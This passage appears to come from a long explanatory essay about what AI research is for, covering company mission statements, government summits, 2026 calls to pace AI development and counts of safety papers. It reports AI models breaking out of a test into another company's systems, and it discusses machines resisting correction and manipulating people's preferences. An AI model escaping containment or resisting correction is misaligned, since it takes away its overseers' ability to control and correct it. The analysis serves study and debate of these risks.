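- nobody knows how to compare the strength of two people's preferences;
- people change, so a machine built in 2022 would have to choose between what its owner wants then and what she will want in 2035;
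- a machine might quietly change people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy.

One answer is to add everyone's welfare together. *AI and uncertainty* reports Russell recalling that he decided the purpose of AI was, in some sense, "the aggregate quality of human experience". This is close to utilitarianism and has the same problems. BBC Science Focus' *How to make AI that works, for us* brings up the philosopher Robert Nozick's "utility monster", a being whose joys and miseries are on a far greater scale than other people's. A machine that maximised total welfare would give this being nearly everything.

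*Beneficent Intelligence* (2023) defines benefit by what people are free to do. An interaction benefits someone if it improves the set of things she could do, the set she has the means to do, or the best life plans open to her. If it improves only the first set, the benefit is weak, because the new options may be trivial. This definition handles manipulation better than counting satisfied preferences does, since talking someone into wanting less does not by itself give her more options. But it measures benefit one person at a time, so somebody still has to weigh a factory owner's gain in freedom against a worker's loss.

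The remaining dispute is about who should decide what counts as beneficial. Russell wants AI researchers to agree on the design of provably beneficial systems first, so that policy-makers have something concrete to regulate. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want the people affected to help choose the goals, with power to dissent and to hold developers to account. Paul Berg and his critics had much the same argument about the biologists at Asilomar. Russell's order is reasonable for an off switch, a technical problem whose aim few people oppose, but it is hard to defend for benefit as a whole, where computer scientists have no special authority. This is another reason to treat safety and benefit separately, since a field can adopt safety as a condition long before anyone agrees on what benefit is.

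### Safety work that makes machines more useful

A different worry is that work on safety also speeds up progress in AI capabilities. In 2022 OpenAI researchers trained a language model on people's ratings of its answers, a method that came partly from alignment research. People preferred the trained model's answers to those of a model more than 100 times as large without this training. The method made language models easier to steer and to sell, and helped make ChatGPT possible.

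Russell sees alignment research as part of AI research, because a machine that does what people mean is a better machine. He told Quanta Magazine that companies would have a huge economic incentive to get values right, since customers would be put off if one or two robots cooked the cat. That may not reassure people who think advanced AI is dangerous, because the same work can make today's systems behave better and also bring forward more capable ones before anybody knows how to control them. Whether the work is good on balance depends on how much of it carries over from weaker systems to stronger ones, which Russell said in 2015 he did not yet know.

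The off-switch results suggest that the market will encourage some kinds of safety but not others. Companies will pay to prevent failures that customers notice, such as a household robot cooking the cat. They have less reason to make a system accept correction in a rare emergency, because customers don't notice whether it would, and making it defer leaves it somewhat less useful every day. If developers supply only the kind of safety that sells, they are treating safety as a selling point and have not made it a condition of the job, as it is for bridge builders.

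### One project or two?

In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the research institute DAIR, and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that AI safety research and the effort to build AGI come from the same set of ideologies and share the aim of a technological utopia. They reject the idea that safety researchers are a check on the people building AGI. The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres trace these ideologies to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. They also say that people building AGI use the language of safety and "benefiting humanity" to evade accountability while their systems harm marginalised groups and concentrate power.

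There is good evidence that the two projects overlap. DeepMind's three founders helped organise the Puerto Rico meeting, and Elon Musk paid for the first round of safety grants the year he co-founded OpenAI. But this doesn't show that the wish for general machines began with these ideologies. The Dartmouth organisers wrote of a truly intelligent machine in 1955, before most of the seven had a name, and Wiener and Joseph Weizenbaum warned about automatic machines without belonging to any of them. Globaia notes in a summary of the paper that not everyone associated with the ideologies holds all their views, and that many people working on AI are unaware of any connection.

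An idea's origin also doesn't determine whether it is true. If a machine with a wrong objective would resist correction, it would do so no matter who first pointed this out. The charge of inherited attitudes also fits Russell poorly. In *Defining Intelligence* he brings up eugenics to praise the geneticists of the 1970s, who could have set out to modify people but decided that the social consequences were undesirable.

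The paper's engineering argument is much stronger and does not depend on the history. Engineers test a product under its standard operating conditions. A system meant for any task in any environment has no such conditions, so nobody can say what would count as passing the test. Jaiswal (2025), summarizing the paper under the same title, *The TESCREAL Bundle*, also identifies the problem of "undefined" applications. Gebru and Torres conclude that researchers should work on defined tasks for which they can develop safety protocols.

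The weak point of the bridge comparison is that a bridge has a site, a span and a maximum load, so "it won't fall down" means that it won't fall down under that load. A general-purpose machine has no comparable set of conditions under which to define safety. Russell's answer is that a machine can be uncertain about its objective and ask, so its designers don't need to foresee every use. That may work in part, but the off-switch game covers only a single decision with a known set of options, while a general-purpose machine is meant to handle any task in any environment. Russell would also have to give up a great deal to accept building only machines with specified uses, because he thinks generality is what would make the tenfold increase in output possible. Gebru and Torres think the benefits he expects from general machines don't justify building something that nobody can test.

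### Doing without AGI as a goal

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 16 researchers from universities, companies and non-profits, reach a similar conclusion without the claims about ideology. They presented their position paper at a leading machine-learning conference in 2025. In it they describe six traps that make it hard for a field to choose good goals, and argue that talk of AGI makes each of them worse:

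- people use the same word for different goals and think that they agree;
- vague concepts make for bad experiments, since almost any result can count as support;
- researchers present a choice about values as a technical matter;
- luck or money decides which goals the field adopts, as when researchers chase top scores on a popular test;
- researchers rely on a tool's generality to put off deciding what it is for;
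- the field leaves out experts in other subjects and the people who will live with the results.

The paper's most telling example of the first and fourth traps is OpenAI. The company publicly defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, but press reports in December 2024 described an agreement with Microsoft that set the mark at $100 billion in profits. The paper recommends that researchers state specific goals, pursue many of them at once, and let more people help choose them.

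Defenders of AGI as a goal could reply that a better definition would deal with most of the traps. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues admit they can't rule this out, but they think the term has acquired too much hype for careful definitions to help. A reply that is harder to answer is that aiming at generality has worked. Researchers used to build separate programs for translation, summarising and writing code, and a single language model now does all three better than most of those programs did. But this is evidence for general methods, which researchers can use without making general intelligence the goal of the field.

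Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite the Dartmouth proposal as an early source of the goal of human-level intelligence. But the proposal's four separate aims are closer to the several specific goals they recommend than to a single overarching goal.

If the field must have one overarching goal, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would choose "the support and benefit of human beings". Russell uses nearly the same words but means something different. He wants general-purpose AI and insists that it be beneficial, whereas they put benefit first and think researchers should pursue general-purpose AI only if it turns out to be a good way of helping people. Their goal is at least as exposed to the first trap as AGI is, since nearly everyone endorses "benefit" but few define it the same way. They would rely on public deliberation to define it, which is slow, and they do not say what AI researchers should do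 in the meantime.

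## What have companies and governments said AI is for since 2017?

The Asilomar principles were not binding, and by 2017 a few companies with mission statements were doing much of the leading work. DeepMind's motto in the mid-2010s was "Solve intelligence. Use it to make the world a better place." The first step alone could take decades. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its own AI laboratory, and the combined company, Google DeepMind, said its mission was to "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity". The new mission made benefit the reason for building AI and added a condition on how to build it.

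Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 as a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public good alongside shareholders' profits. Anthropic's first certificate of incorporation defined that good as responsibly developing and maintaining advanced AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Later versions changed it to the long-term benefit of humanity. Anthropic also says its mission is to ensure that the world "safely makes the transition through transformative AI". That wording implies that transformative AI is coming anyway, so Anthropic has to explain how it will help with the transition, but not why anyone should build the technology.

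### What happened to "safely"?

As a non-profit, OpenAI has to describe its mission on a tax form every year, and the US tax authority can check its conduct against the description. Ebrahim, a professor of management at Tufts University, noticed that the word "safely" had been dropped from the form for 2024. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, then wrongly reported that every earlier filing had contained the word. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, extracted the wording from each year's form and found these changes.

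| Tax year | What OpenAI changed | What remained about safety |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | First version: "advance digital intelligence" to benefit humanity | Help the world build "safe AI technology" |
| 2018 | Removed the wish to share plans and capabilities openly | The same |
| 2020 | Cut "as a whole" after "humanity" | The same |
| 2021 | Now meant to "build general-purpose artificial intelligence" itself | Develop and responsibly deploy "safe AI technology" |
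| 2022 | Added "safely" before "benefits humanity" | "Safely" and "safe AI technology" |
| 2024 | Replaced everything with one sentence | Nothing |

The word "safely" appeared in OpenAI's mission statement only in its 2022 and 2023 tax filings. All the earlier forms mentioned safe AI technology, so the 2024 form is the first whose mission statement doesn't refer to safety. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 gives the mission as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, signed it in November 2025. In the same form's description of its activities, the company still writes of AI that "safely benefits humanity".

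The reports about "safely" drew attention away from another deletion. From 2016 to 2023, OpenAI described itself on the form as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". That had been hard to believe since 2019, when the company set up a for-profit arm and took $1 billion from Microsoft. OpenAI removed the phrase about six years later, in the same autumn that it completed a restructuring that left its non-profit foundation with 26% of the business.

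Ebrahim argues that it will be hard to hold OpenAI's boards accountable for safety when the mission doesn't mention it. Gioino quotes OpenAI's answer that the words and approach changed to serve the same goal, "benefiting humanity". The attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained a condition that directors consider only the mission, not shareholders' interests, on questions of safety and security. But this makes the mission's wording more important, because a director who must consult a mission that doesn't mention safety can argue that releasing a risky product early benefits humanity.

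OpenAI's founding announcement has also lost the word "safely". Originally, it said AI should be as broadly and evenly distributed "as is possible safely". Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, reproduced that text for the Future of Life Institute on 11 December 2015, the day it came out, and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the same words from OpenAI's website a day later. The copy now on OpenAI's site (OpenAI, 2015) reads "as possible". It isn't clear when or why the word was removed. In the original, the founders accepted safety as a limit on how widely they would share AI.

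### Capability as the safety plan

The one-sentence mission used in 2025 comes word for word from OpenAI's charter, published in April 2018. The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) took the charter to mean that OpenAI's mission was now to make machines smarter than people. In the charter, OpenAI names benefit as its goal but argues that it must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to deal with AGI's effects on society, because advocacy for policy and safety would not be enough. An organisation that accepts this argument can hold benefit as its only goal and still spend nearly all its money on capability.

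In 2018 OpenAI also promised that if another project that shared its values and its concern for safety came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. OpenAI was worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for precautions. It said a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

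In April 2026, Altman (2026) kept the mission sentence in *Our principles* and listed five principles under it: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. He neither repeated nor withdrew the promise to stop competing. He wrote that there will be periods when OpenAI needs to work with governments and other AGI efforts to solve serious safety problems before going further. He gave no condition that would trigger such a period, and the plan depends on their cooperation, whereas in 2018 OpenAI had promised to act by itself. In June, OpenAI (2026) put the same mission and principles at the top of its public policy agenda.

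Altman also used the principles to explain some of OpenAI's spending, writing that the company buys huge amounts of computing power while its revenue is relatively small because it believes in universal prosperity. The Decoder read the whole text as a rationale for the business. It pointed out that Altman offers a choice between a few companies controlling superintelligence and everyone having access to it, but leaves out a market with many competing providers. OpenAI can remain a central provider in the future he prefers. The criticism is fair, since people who all use one company's system have access to AI without having much power over it.

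Anthropic weakened a promise of its own two months before Altman's essay. Its 2023 safety policy had committed it to pause training if its safeguards fell behind what its models could do. Version 3.0, in force from 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge, and Anthropic would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. The argument for the change is that if a careful company stops alone, less careful ones will take the lead. But the new policy would not require a pause in a close race, when the temptation to cut corners is greatest.

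### Did safety meetings create the laboratories?

If people who worry about AI keep founding companies to build it, their meetings may have sped up what they feared. The clearest documented case is DeepMind. For *Ego, fear and money*, Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023) interviewed more than 80 executives, scientists and entrepreneurs. They report that in 2010 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was already warning about advanced AI, introduced DeepMind's Demis Hassabis to the investor Peter Thiel at a party at Thiel's house. The party took place around the time of the Singularity Summit, a conference run by Yudkowsky's institute, where Hassabis spoke. Thiel and his firm then became DeepMind's first major investors, putting in £1.4 million.

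Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever both attended the Puerto Rico meeting in January 2015. Musk gave the organisers $10 million for safety research that month, and in December he became co-chair of OpenAI, with Sutskever as research director. Musk, Thiel and the other backers committed $1 billion to OpenAI, although it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of this in the first few years. People who worked on AI safety treated OpenAI as part of their community. The Future of Life Institute republished the announcement the same day, and the community's *Timeline of AI safety* lists OpenAI's founding and the Puerto Rico conference together as signs that AI safety was becoming mainstream.

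These links show that the same people were involved, but not that the meeting caused the company. Musk has given a different cause. In April 2026 he testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI that it exists because Larry Page of Google called him a "specieist", someone who favours humans over digital forms of life (Fortune, 2026). Metz and colleagues place that quarrel at Musk's birthday party in July 2015. But emails released in the lawsuit show that Altman had already approached Musk on 25 May. Altman doubted that anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". By 24 June he was proposing a mission, a governing board and a building. If the quarrel took place in July, it may have strengthened Musk's commitment, but it cannot have been the source of the idea. Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson dates the quarrel to 2013,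 which would fit Musk's account better.

Metz and colleagues do not mention the Puerto Rico meeting in their account of how OpenAI began. Musk had been worried about AI since Hassabis told him, about three years earlier, that superintelligent machines might follow people to Mars. He had also invested in DeepMind, and lost his influence over it when Google bought the company. He and Altman would probably have started OpenAI without the meeting. Others were also building laboratories, for commercial reasons. In 2012, Google paid $44 million for Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students after an auction that included Microsoft and the Chinese company Baidu.

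Worry about AI's dangers had more influence than any meeting. It led to the argument, summarized in Altman's email, that someone will build advanced AI regardless, so it is better for careful people to build it first. Mustafa Suleyman, another DeepMind founder, told the reporters that he saw no contradiction in this, because the aim was to reduce the dangers, not to stop the work.

Careful people also distrust one another. Musk did not trust Google with DeepMind, so he helped to found OpenAI. Dario Amodei and others thought OpenAI had become too commercial after the Microsoft deal, tried to have Altman removed, failed, and founded Anthropic. Musk, who had left OpenAI in 2018, started xAI in 2023. Each founder could reasonably think that another careful laboratory would make the world safer, but together they produced the race that OpenAI had warned about in its charter and made it more likely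 that someone would build the technology regardless.

### From "safety" to "action" and "impact"

Governments took up the subject in November 2023, when Britain invited 27 other governments and the EU to Bletchley Park. Three more summits followed.

| Summit | Declared aim | Who declined to sign |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park, 1–2 November 2023 | A shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models | None of the governments present; the United States and China both signed |
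| AI Seoul Summit, 21–22 May 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | China joined the ministers' session but did not sign their statement |
| AI Action Summit, Paris, 10–11 February 2025 | "Inclusive and sustainable" AI for people and the planet | The United States and Britain |
| India AI Impact Summit, New Delhi, February 2026 | Welfare for all, with wider access to AI | No major AI power; about 90 governments and organisations endorsed the text |

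Britain called the Bletchley meeting to discuss AI's dangers, and the delegates spent most of it doing so. The governments agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or not. But they opened their declaration by describing AI's enormous opportunities, so the summit series covered AI's benefits from the start.

At the Seoul summit, companies made the most specific promise of the series. Sixteen developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, agreed to set thresholds for severe risk and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below them. Anthropic's policy of February 2026 is hard to reconcile with this promise, which did not depend on a company being ahead of its rivals.

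The two governments that refused to sign in Paris, the United States and Britain, had nearly opposite complaints. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety", and warned against excessive regulation. The British government said that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal well enough with the harder questions of national security. Amodei, who wanted more attention to the risks, called the summit a missed opportunity. In New Delhi a year later, both countries endorsed the declaration, which was voluntary and mainly about spreading the benefits of AI. The American delegation there also said that it rejected global governance of AI.

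Britain and the United States also renamed the institutes they had set up around the time of Bletchley to test advanced models. In February 2025 Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would focus on risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. That June the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

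The change in summit titles may partly reflect the change in hosts, who choose the titles. France wanted investment in European AI. India wanted to speak for countries that were more afraid of missing AI's benefits than of losing control of it. If India had hosted in 2023 and Britain in 2026, the titles might have come in the opposite order. The purpose of the meetings did change, from preventing disasters to spreading benefits, but that is weaker evidence about what the governments wanted.

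American policy is the best test because its language changed most sharply. The Straits Times' *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare, leaders warn* reports that earlier in 2026 the US government blocked new models from Anthropic and OpenAI on national security grounds, then later reversed the orders. In mid-2026 President Trump signed an executive order for voluntary government testing of frontier models. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* describes this as a defeat for officials who opposed regulation. Transformer also covers a draft bill in Congress that would give the renamed American institute $100 million a year. Officials had dropped the word "safety" but kept testing models, now calling the work security. The main concern they gave up was unfair treatment, which had never been central to Bletchley either.

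### The declarations of 2026

In March 2026 the Future of Life Institute, which had convened the 2015 and 2017 meetings, organised *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) with very different partners. The declaration's backers are about 40 organisations, including the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the Progressive Democrats of America. They want AI to serve people instead of replacing them, with humans in charge and no concentration of power. They also want a ban on developing superintelligence until someone has shown that it is safe, and criminal liability for executives whose systems cause catastrophes. More than a million people had signed by September.

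In 2017 the institute's guests at Asilomar agreed that people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity, which allowed companies to start at once. In 2026 the institute wanted companies to wait for proof. The declaration also conflicts with OpenAI's mission, although both are about benefiting people. OpenAI defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most paid work, which teachers' and actors' unions are unlikely to count as a benefit.

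*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of AI companies, asked the US government on 28 July to support an international effort to develop technical and political tools for deliberately setting the pace of automated AI research. A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that two of its models had broken out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. The signatories wrote that AI research might soon be largely automatic, and that capabilities might then grow "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They asked for an international effort because each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

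Shivam explains in *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* that the signatories wanted governments to have the means to slow AI ready in case it began to improve itself faster than institutions could cope with. They were not asking for an immediate slowdown. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter had demanded much more, a six-month halt, which no leading laboratory took up. But the 2026 signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, and Shane Legg, a founder of DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement as companies. Sutskever, who now runs a company called Safe Superintelligence, signed with a warning that "a bad implementation can make things worse".

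Altman did not sign, though he said on a podcast that day that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society can harden itself against new capabilities. Amodei went further on 12 September, in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Homeland Security Newswire lists his three steps:

1. Companies admit independent safety reviewers to work inside them.
2. The industry in democratic countries agrees on common safety standards.
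3. Governments make global agreements.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Altman promised that OpenAI would match it, and Musk posted that Amodei was right. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was less supportive. He suggested that the industry did not need to slow down together, citing Meta's decision to hold back one of its own models over safety and security.

Trump refused to slow AI down and at the end of September vowed never to "stifle" it. On 29 September he and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord on superintelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Like Amodei's first step, it lets outsiders check a company's work. But a company can be found to follow its own procedures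 while developing AI as fast as ever, so the employees' request for a way to set the pace was still unanswered.

### Do these calls serve the companies that make them?

Sceptics have good reason to be suspicious when market leaders ask for a slowdown, because one that those leaders help to design may preserve their lead. Audits and licences cost a large company little compared with its revenue, but they can keep a small one out. Amodei's plan includes strict limits on exports of AI chips, which would hold back Chinese competitors. A warning that a product is dangerously powerful also advertises the product. Homeland Security Newswire asks in its headline whether the proposal is a safety pause or a "strategic retreat".

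Some of the people calling for a slowdown share part of this worry. Shivam reports that several signatories of the July statement did not want rules that favour a handful of large companies. Altman said that any arrangement must not feel like collusion or "regulatory capture", in which an industry controls its regulators. Rivals who agree among themselves to hold back a product may also break competition law. This legal risk gives them an honest reason to ask a government to organise the slowdown, but it also lets them carry on at full speed until the government does.

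Supporters can reply that a cap on the most capable systems would restrict the leading companies, while those further back could keep going until they reached it, so the leaders would lose some of their advantage. The sceptics' argument is therefore stronger against licensing, which affects everyone, than against such a cap. The July signatories also included the chief scientists of Meta's AI division and of Thinking Machines, which have less of a lead to protect. That is only limited evidence against self-interest, because a company that is behind gains when the leaders have to wait. Nearly everyone in the industry can find some private advantage in a slowdown, so motive is a poor guide to whether automated research could outrun human control or whether a slowdown is needed.

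The sacrifices companies will accept are a better test of their sincerity. The draft bill that Transformer covers would require developers to hire licensed outside auditors, who would judge whether a company follows its precautions and whether those precautions are good enough. An aide to one of the sponsors said the final version would require companies to do what the auditors thought necessary. A company that campaigned for that clause would be giving up some control over its own releases, which no company did by signing the accord. The bill also has advantages for big developers, since it would stop states for three years from regulating how companies develop models. Transformer's editor thought it had little chance of passing.

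In February Anthropic gave up its promise to pause on its own. Around the start of June it called for the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause", and in September its head asked the whole industry to slow down. A sceptic would say that Anthropic replaced its own duty with one that would bind everyone but may never take effect, while a defender would say that it had learned why pausing alone does not work. Its agreement to admit reviewers is the only one of these commitments that it can be held to without anyone else's consent.

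### The Curve

The mood at a gathering in Berkeley, California, in early October was bleaker than the official texts. *What I saw around the Curve, 2026* (Pariser, 2026) describes a few hundred researchers, executives, activists, politicians and journalists who were friendly on the surface, but beneath that Pariser found "fear and dread bordering on panic". He warns that he saw only a small part of the event, and people who attend a conference about AI's risks are more likely than most to fear them. Still, many of the guests worked at the leading laboratories. A friend at one of them heard a rival's plan for keeping its systems under control and told Pariser that it was basically the same as his own laboratory's plan, that each covered about the next 14 months, and that nobody had a reasonable plan for afterwards.

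Pariser writes that setting the pace of AI had become a much more mainstream position within a year. Some guests wanted to go further. Congressman Ro Khanna called for a temporary ban on recursive self-improvement, and AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio pressed panel after panel to support a ban. At a session on how to stop recursive self-improvement, a speaker quoted I. J. Good's line about the last invention and reminded the audience of his proviso about control.

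The panellists struggled to define what a ban on self-improvement would cover. AI systems already write code, monitor experiments and sometimes think of new ones, so there is no obvious point at which ordinary help with research becomes self-improvement. To avoid this problem, one panellist suggested that a laboratory be allowed to use a model for its own research only after the model had been available to the public for some months. This would slow the cycle in which each model helps to build the next, and an inspector could check the release date without judging how much of the research the model had done. But it would also tempt companies to release models before they had finished testing them.

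In another session, two debaters agreed that too much control over the pace of AI could put one government in charge of it, and that too little could put one company or government in charge. One wanted Congress to pass a law urgently. The other preferred to make developers liable for harm and require all the laboratories to join a mutual insurer, so that each would pay for the risks the others took and have a reason to watch them. Pariser doubted that insurance could work in time, since legal risk had taken more than 15 years to catch up with social media, and one of the debaters added that nobody knows how to price a policy when the risks include everyone dying.

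## Has the work of AI researchers changed with the stated purpose?

Most AI researchers spend their time on experiments and papers rather than mission statements or declarations, so a change in the field's purpose should show up in their research.

The best-known study of such papers is *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), by Abeba Birhane and colleagues. Birhane's thesis, *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), describes the method. The team took 100 of the most cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They went through more than 3,500 sentences from the abstracts, introductions, discussions and conclusions, and noted each quality that authors praised in their own work. Two people annotated 40% of the papers independently. Their agreement was 0.61 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect,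 which by convention just qualifies as substantial.

*Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) reports that performance was the quality authors praised most often, appearing in 87% of the papers in the study's 2021 version. Generalisation, efficiency and novelty were also common. In the final version, Birhane and colleagues found that 15% of the papers connected the project to a need in society and 1% discussed harm it might do. Two of the four sample years came after the Asilomar principles of 2017, so at most one of the influential papers sampled from those years discussed a possible harm.

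One could reply that a researcher who finds a faster way to train a network may have little to say about society. Selecting papers by citations also favours general methods, because other researchers can build on them. The sample is therefore better evidence of what the field rewarded than of what a typical researcher was doing. But rewards influence later work. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* describes a feedback loop in which emphasis on performance steers later research further towards performance.

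The newest papers in the study date from 2019, and nobody appears to have coded later ones in the same way. The nearest follow-up, *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025), uses a different scheme of values and covers only abstracts. Authors who discuss harms usually do so near the end of a paper, so a study of abstracts can't show whether the share of papers discussing them has risen from 1%.

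### Growth and share

Counting safety papers is simpler than coding values, but the growth in their number and their share of the field can give opposite impressions. Suppose researchers publish 100,000 AI papers in one year, 1,000 of them on safety, and some years later publish 200,000, with 3,000 on safety. Safety papers have tripled, but their share has risen only from 1% to 1.5%, because researchers also published 98,000 more papers on other subjects. The growth in number matters for judging whether enough people are working on safety, but the share is a better guide to what the field as a whole is doing.

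Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology tracks scientific publications through its Emerging Technology Observatory, which found that safety research made up 2% of all AI research, according to Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* (2024). DailyAI's *Just 2% of AI research is looking at safety* (2024) reports that the figure covers 2017 to 2022 and comes from a collection of more than 260 million publications. The Observatory had to write its own definition of safety research because the subject has no authoritative journal and no widely accepted standards for what belongs in it, as its *How we define AI safety tools* explains.

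In its newer figures, the Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI safety* lists 11,829 safety articles with an American author for 2019–2024, or 21% of the world total, which implies about 56,000 articles worldwide. Output grew by 66% in the United States over the period, 365% in China and 1,481% in India. These figures do not show whether safety became a larger part of the field in any of these countries, because researchers were also publishing more on other AI topics.

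*How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the newest estimate of the share. The project used a language model to classify every paper accepted since 2019 at three leading conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR), based on its title and abstract. Of 55,794 papers, 2,328 (4.2%) were classified as AI safety, which was kept separate from fairness, truthfulness and general reliability. The share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, though the 2026 figure doesn't include NeurIPS, which had not yet taken place.

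The number of safety papers rose from 9 to 999, more than a hundredfold increase. Their share grew only about 25 times because the conferences also accepted far more papers on other subjects. The 2026 share implies about 11,000 such papers at two conferences, compared with fewer than 3,000 at all three in 2019. Safety therefore became a visible part of the field's most prestigious research without displacing work on other subjects.

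The observatory counts AI articles of every kind, including many by engineers and doctors who apply AI to their own subjects, while the forum post covers only three conferences where researchers develop new methods. The difference between the observatory's 2% and this 8.3% therefore does not show a fourfold rise since 2022.

The dates fit poorly with the idea that the meetings caused the change. Four years after the 2015 open letter, the three conferences accepted nine papers that fit the post's definition of safety. The share of safety papers rose especially fast between 2023 and 2024, just after ChatGPT had given researchers a powerful system to test and the public a reason to worry. The Future of Life Institute appears in the acknowledgments of 8 of the safety papers, while Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, appears in 120. However, the institute's first grants mostly paid for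 work before 2019, and some of that work, such as proofs that software meets its specification, might not count as safety under the post's definition.

Most of the recent growth came from outside the organisations that specialise in safety. In 2019, 5 of the 9 papers had a link to such an organisation or its funders, compared with 150 of the 954 papers that the project could retrieve for 2026. That is a fall from over half to 16%, much larger than the "slight decline" described in the post, though nine papers is a very small baseline. If the pattern is real, ordinary machine-learning researchers have taken up the subject, which is stronger evidence of a change in the field than growth among specialists would be.

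### What a count of papers leaves out

Any count of safety papers depends on someone's decision about which papers qualify. The largest topics in the forum post's count are interpretability, or working out what happens inside a model, with 657 papers, training models to behave as intended, with 457, and adversarial robustness, with 298. Robustness researchers try to stop small, deliberate changes to an input from fooling a model, and they were doing this with image classifiers well before most of them called it safety. An author who expects reviewers or funders to like the word "safety" can also add it to an abstract without changing the experiment, and a classifier that reads only titles and abstracts may then count the paper.

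Relabelling is harder in topics that barely existed before. According to the post, work on dangerous capabilities, deception by models and monitoring grew from almost nothing. These three topics account for 142 papers, about 6% of the total. Methods for keeping an untrustworthy model under control account for 9 papers. So some of the work is plainly new, but most of the growth is in topics where relabelling could explain part of it. Much of that work also makes models more useful, so a paper can count as both safety and capability research.

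The counts also miss a great deal of safety work. Many safety researchers publish in workshops, preprints and blog posts, as the forum post acknowledges. Company product teams build filters, test models before release and investigate abuse, usually without publishing. Outside researchers have trouble filling the gap. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) argues that they would probably need legal protection to study companies' deployed systems through purpose-built access. Without it, they depend on partnerships with the companies.

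Publications are an especially poor guide to AI companies' research. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, a January 2026 count covering OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, opens with a warning that it may measure its variable accurately but that the variable has a dubious connection to what matters. A company that keeps its capability research secret and publishes its safety research will look more devoted to safety than it is. A small safety paper also counts as much as a paper about a model that was very expensive to train.

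### What researchers say they want

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences since 2016. One question is whether society should prioritize research on reducing AI's risks more than it does now.

| Round | Respondents | Want more or much more priority for safety research | Year by which they give machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people |
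|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | About half | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 69% | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 70% | 2047 |
| December 2024, published September 2026 | 1,580 | 72% | 2042 |

Most of the change in attitudes to safety happened by 2022, before ChatGPT and before most of the conference papers. The share of surveyed researchers who wanted safety to have "much more" priority more than doubled between 2016 and 2022, to about a third. AI Impacts' *2023 AI survey of 2778 six things* reports about the same share in the next round. The meetings of 2015 and 2017 may have contributed by making the subject respectable, but AI systems also improved a great deal in those six years.

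The later figures are roughly flat, but they measure the priority researchers want relative to the present. Safety research was growing, so a researcher who asked for more in both 2022 and 2024 was asking for a larger amount in 2024.

Respondents could ask for more safety research without saying what should shrink to make room for it. Another question in the latest round came closer to a choice. AI Impacts asked what global pace of AI development over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report on the results, says 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current pace and 34% a slower one. If similar people answered both questions, at least a third of researchers wanted more safety research and also wanted AI to advance at least as fast as it was, which means they saw safety as an addition to the old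 purpose.

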